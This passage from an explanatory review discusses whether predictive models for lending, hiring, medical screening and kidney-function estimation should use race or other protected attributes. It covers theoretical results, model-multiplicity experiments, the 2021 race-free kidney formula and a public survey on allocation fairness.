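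The answer depends on the other inputs. Each group has a best rule, the one based on V that gives that group its lowest possible error. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules. Liang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, banning the attribute makes every such policymaker worse off if and only if the inputs are strictly group-balanced.

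Balance arises when a feature means different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest the example of frequent changes of address, which might be a good sign in high-income borrowers who move for better jobs and a bad sign in low-income borrowers who move because of evictions. In Morgenstern and Roth's extreme example, a feature's meaning is reversed in the minority, so any blind rule that is right about one group is wrong about the other.

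Skew arises when the inputs are more informative about one group than the other. Suppose half of each group has the outcome, and a yes-or-no score is right for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 1/4 and 1/3, and knowing the group can't reduce either. A policymaker who cares most about the worse-off group therefore loses nothing from a ban on using the attribute, but one who cares only about the gap between the error rates does. This second policymaker could use the attribute to make deliberately worse decisions about the first group until both error rates were 1/3, but under a ban could equalise them only by ignoring the score, which raises both to 1/2.

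The worked example is also skewed. Let refusing someone who would repay cost 1 and lending to someone who defaults cost 2.

| Rule | Average cost, group Z = 0 | Average cost, group Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone (best for Z = 0) | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Approve only long histories (best for Z = 1) | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Group Z = 0 has the lower cost under both rules. A blind lender that maximises its earnings already uses the second rule, so allowing it to use Z would lower the cost for group Z = 0 by 0.02 and leave the cost for group Z = 1 unchanged.

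Even with balanced inputs, the theorem doesn't mean that a regulator should give lenders Z unaltered, and Liang and colleagues note that hiding Z may still be better. In the model, the regulator controls what information a lender receives, and the lender then chooses the most accurate rule it can. The regulator gains from Z partly because it can blur the information differently for each group, for example by adding noise to one group's scores. Liang and colleagues also point out that under such a policy, the lender's algorithm could be formally blind while two people who differ only in their group have different chances of a loan. A court might well call that disparate treatment.

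It isn't clear how often inputs are balanced. Liang and colleagues checked two healthcare datasets. One was skewed and the other was borderline, with equal errors for the two groups, so neither seems to meet the strict condition for balance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical methods for studying these trade-offs in sample data. The distinction is still useful in practice, because raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap can be justified only if the inputs are skewed. Liang and colleagues make this point, and *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, restates it.

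A second theorem shows that if a university may use race, banning test scores makes every policymaker worse off, provided the scores would change some admissions decisions for the less accurately predicted group. If the university may not use race, a policymaker who cares enough about the gap may want to ban test scores as well.

### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, defend blindness on practical grounds. Under model multiplicity, many models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. If deleting Z produces one of these models and brings the groups' selection rates closer together, accuracy is a poor reason to keep Z.

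Multiplicity comes mostly from people near the cut-off. If someone has a 52% chance of the outcome, predicting "yes" is right 52% of the time and predicting "no" is right 48%. If a tenth of the population had that same chance, a model could reverse its predictions for all of them and lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Höltgen and Oliver compared models with and without a protected attribute on three datasets. Two came from US census surveys, one on income and one on employment, with more than a million records each and sex and race as the protected attributes. The third covered 69,372 Swiss jobseekers, with gender and citizenship as the attributes. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and selected everyone with a predicted probability of at least one half. Deleting the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it narrowed the gap in selection rates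 by 15% to 80%.

A smaller test shows how this can happen. The researchers predicted whether New Yorkers earned more than $50,000, using only education and sex. A logistic regression that included sex selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women, because women needed roughly a master's degree to be selected and men only an associate's degree. When sex was left out, the model selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

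Logistic regression caused some of the original gap. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each group, and the amount that raises a probability from 0.90 to 0.95 also raises one from 0.50 to 0.68. A difference that is modest for most people can therefore be large at the cut-off. Boosted trees, which are more flexible, selected 38.9% of men and 21.2% of women when sex was an input. That gap is smaller but still much larger than the blind model's.

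The researchers then considered a proposed Austrian system that would have offered costly job training only to people with a medium chance of finding work. Its published formula lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for care obligations, which it didn't count for men. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the poorest prospects, which would not get the training. Officials said the formula reflected the real labour market. Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from the Swiss records. With boosted trees, deleting gender reduced the share of women excluded from training from 8.3% to 6.1% and raised the share of men from 3.9% to 4.5%. The model ranked jobseekers almost as well as before.

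This is good evidence that including Z often adds little accuracy, but a smaller gap doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. In the worked example, a lender that uses Z approves everyone in group Z = 0 and 40% of group Z = 1, while a blind lender approves 80% and 40%, respectively. The gap narrows by 20 points only because the blind lender rejects ten more applicants from group Z = 0. Höltgen and Oliver advise developers to build both models where possible and to justify any use of a protected attribute, but they don't recommend blindness as a default.

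Other researchers doubt that multiplicity can deliver all that its supporters hope for. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that it may fall short when there are more qualified candidates than places, since many different allocations are then equally good. Globus-Harris and Garg, in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, note that searching a large set of models for a fairer one takes a lot of computing, and that the result may not hold up on new data. Deleting a column takes much less, but gives the developer only one alternative.

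### Equal treatment, trust and misuse

Some people support blindness mainly because they believe it is wrong to treat people differently based on a group they were born into, even if the group's average is informative. Lawyers call such treatment statistical discrimination, and Starr (2023) discusses medical examples, including kidney diagnosis and a score for attempting vaginal birth after a caesarean. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that blindness is defensible on these grounds, but they want its supporters to acknowledge how it harms patients.

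A problem for this view is that a model without Z still uses group averages, which it picks up from other features through the proxy effect. Someone who objects to statistical discrimination should probably prefer Pope and Sydnor's averaging formula, which removes the proxy effect, even though its predictions are less accurate.

Another argument against using race is that it could make patients trust doctors less. Coots and colleagues think this might outweigh the benefits in diabetes screening, and judging by their figures, a small drop in screening would be enough. Screening a patient with a 10% risk is worth 70 × 0.10 − 1 = 6. The average gain to Asian patients from using race is 0.077, so it would disappear if distrust led about one in 80 of them to avoid a screening of that value. For Black patients, whose average gain is 0.0004, one in 15,000 would be enough. But Coots and colleagues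 didn't measure trust, and patients might also lose confidence in a score that they know underestimates their risk.

Critics also worry that including race in a medical formula encourages doctors to think of racial differences as biological, when many result from living conditions. Such a formula can also perpetuate past neglect. One US heart-failure score treated Black patients as lower-risk, which could have led doctors to refer fewer of them to cardiologists.

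Giving a model Z doesn't correct errors in Y, and those errors make this danger worse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model that used race, but took a doctor's diagnosis alone as the outcome, without blood tests. The model underestimated risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps because they had less access to doctors.

### The kidney formula

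The best-known case of removing race from a deployed formula involves kidney function. Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. This rate is laborious to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 2009, a widely used US formula also raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured rates at the same creatinine level.

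A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay diagnosis and treatment. In the United States, patients who aren't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to 20. If the laboratory recorded a patient as Black, an estimate that would otherwise have been 18 became 20.9, and the patient could not yet start building up waiting time.

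In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race, which Coots and colleagues say has largely replaced the old one. Its developers refitted the formula rather than just dropping the 16% adjustment, which would have treated Black patients as though they were white. They compared each option's estimates with directly measured rates.

| Formula | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
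|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula without the adjustment | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black patients, the typical error stayed about the same size but changed direction, so it now tends to lead to earlier diagnosis and transplant listing. For everyone else, the estimates became less accurate, and some of them may now be diagnosed later. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when kidney function is poor.

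From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black kidney candidates had lost under the old formulas. By March 2024, hospitals had restored an average of about two years to more than 14,000 people. To do this, they had to know which candidates were Black. Since the number of kidneys didn't change, other candidates moved down the list.

The developers also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made a formula without race more accurate and shrank the difference between the groups' errors. Cystatin C helps because it supplies some of the information about kidney function that race had stood in for. The American Heart Association has since released its own heart-disease equations without race, called PREVENT.

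### Which facts matter, and what they leave open

An organisation that has Z for a sample of past cases can measure much of the effect of withholding it. It can compare actual outcomes with blind predictions for each group near the cut-off, count the people whose decisions would change, and estimate what each of them would gain or lose. Using Z brings little benefit if those people would be nearly as well off either way, as in diabetes screening, but the same errors matter much more if the organisation is rationing something valuable. The organisation should also check whether the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group, and whether a better input could replace Z, as cystatin C partly did. How people react to the use of race is also a factual question, but it is harder to study.

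Measurement can't establish whether it is wrong in itself to treat two otherwise identical people differently because of their race, or how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. The second question hardly arises in diabetes screening, where accurate predictions help everyone, but it is unavoidable with transplants and loans.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put a question of this kind to 144 Americans. A fictional city had money for rides to court, and Black residents lived farther away, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible would get 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally would get 710 more people to court. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient option, and the most popular choice was to match the city's racial makeup. The survey suggests that many people would accept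 a slightly worse overall result for a principle they consider fair, though it didn't ask about blindness to race.
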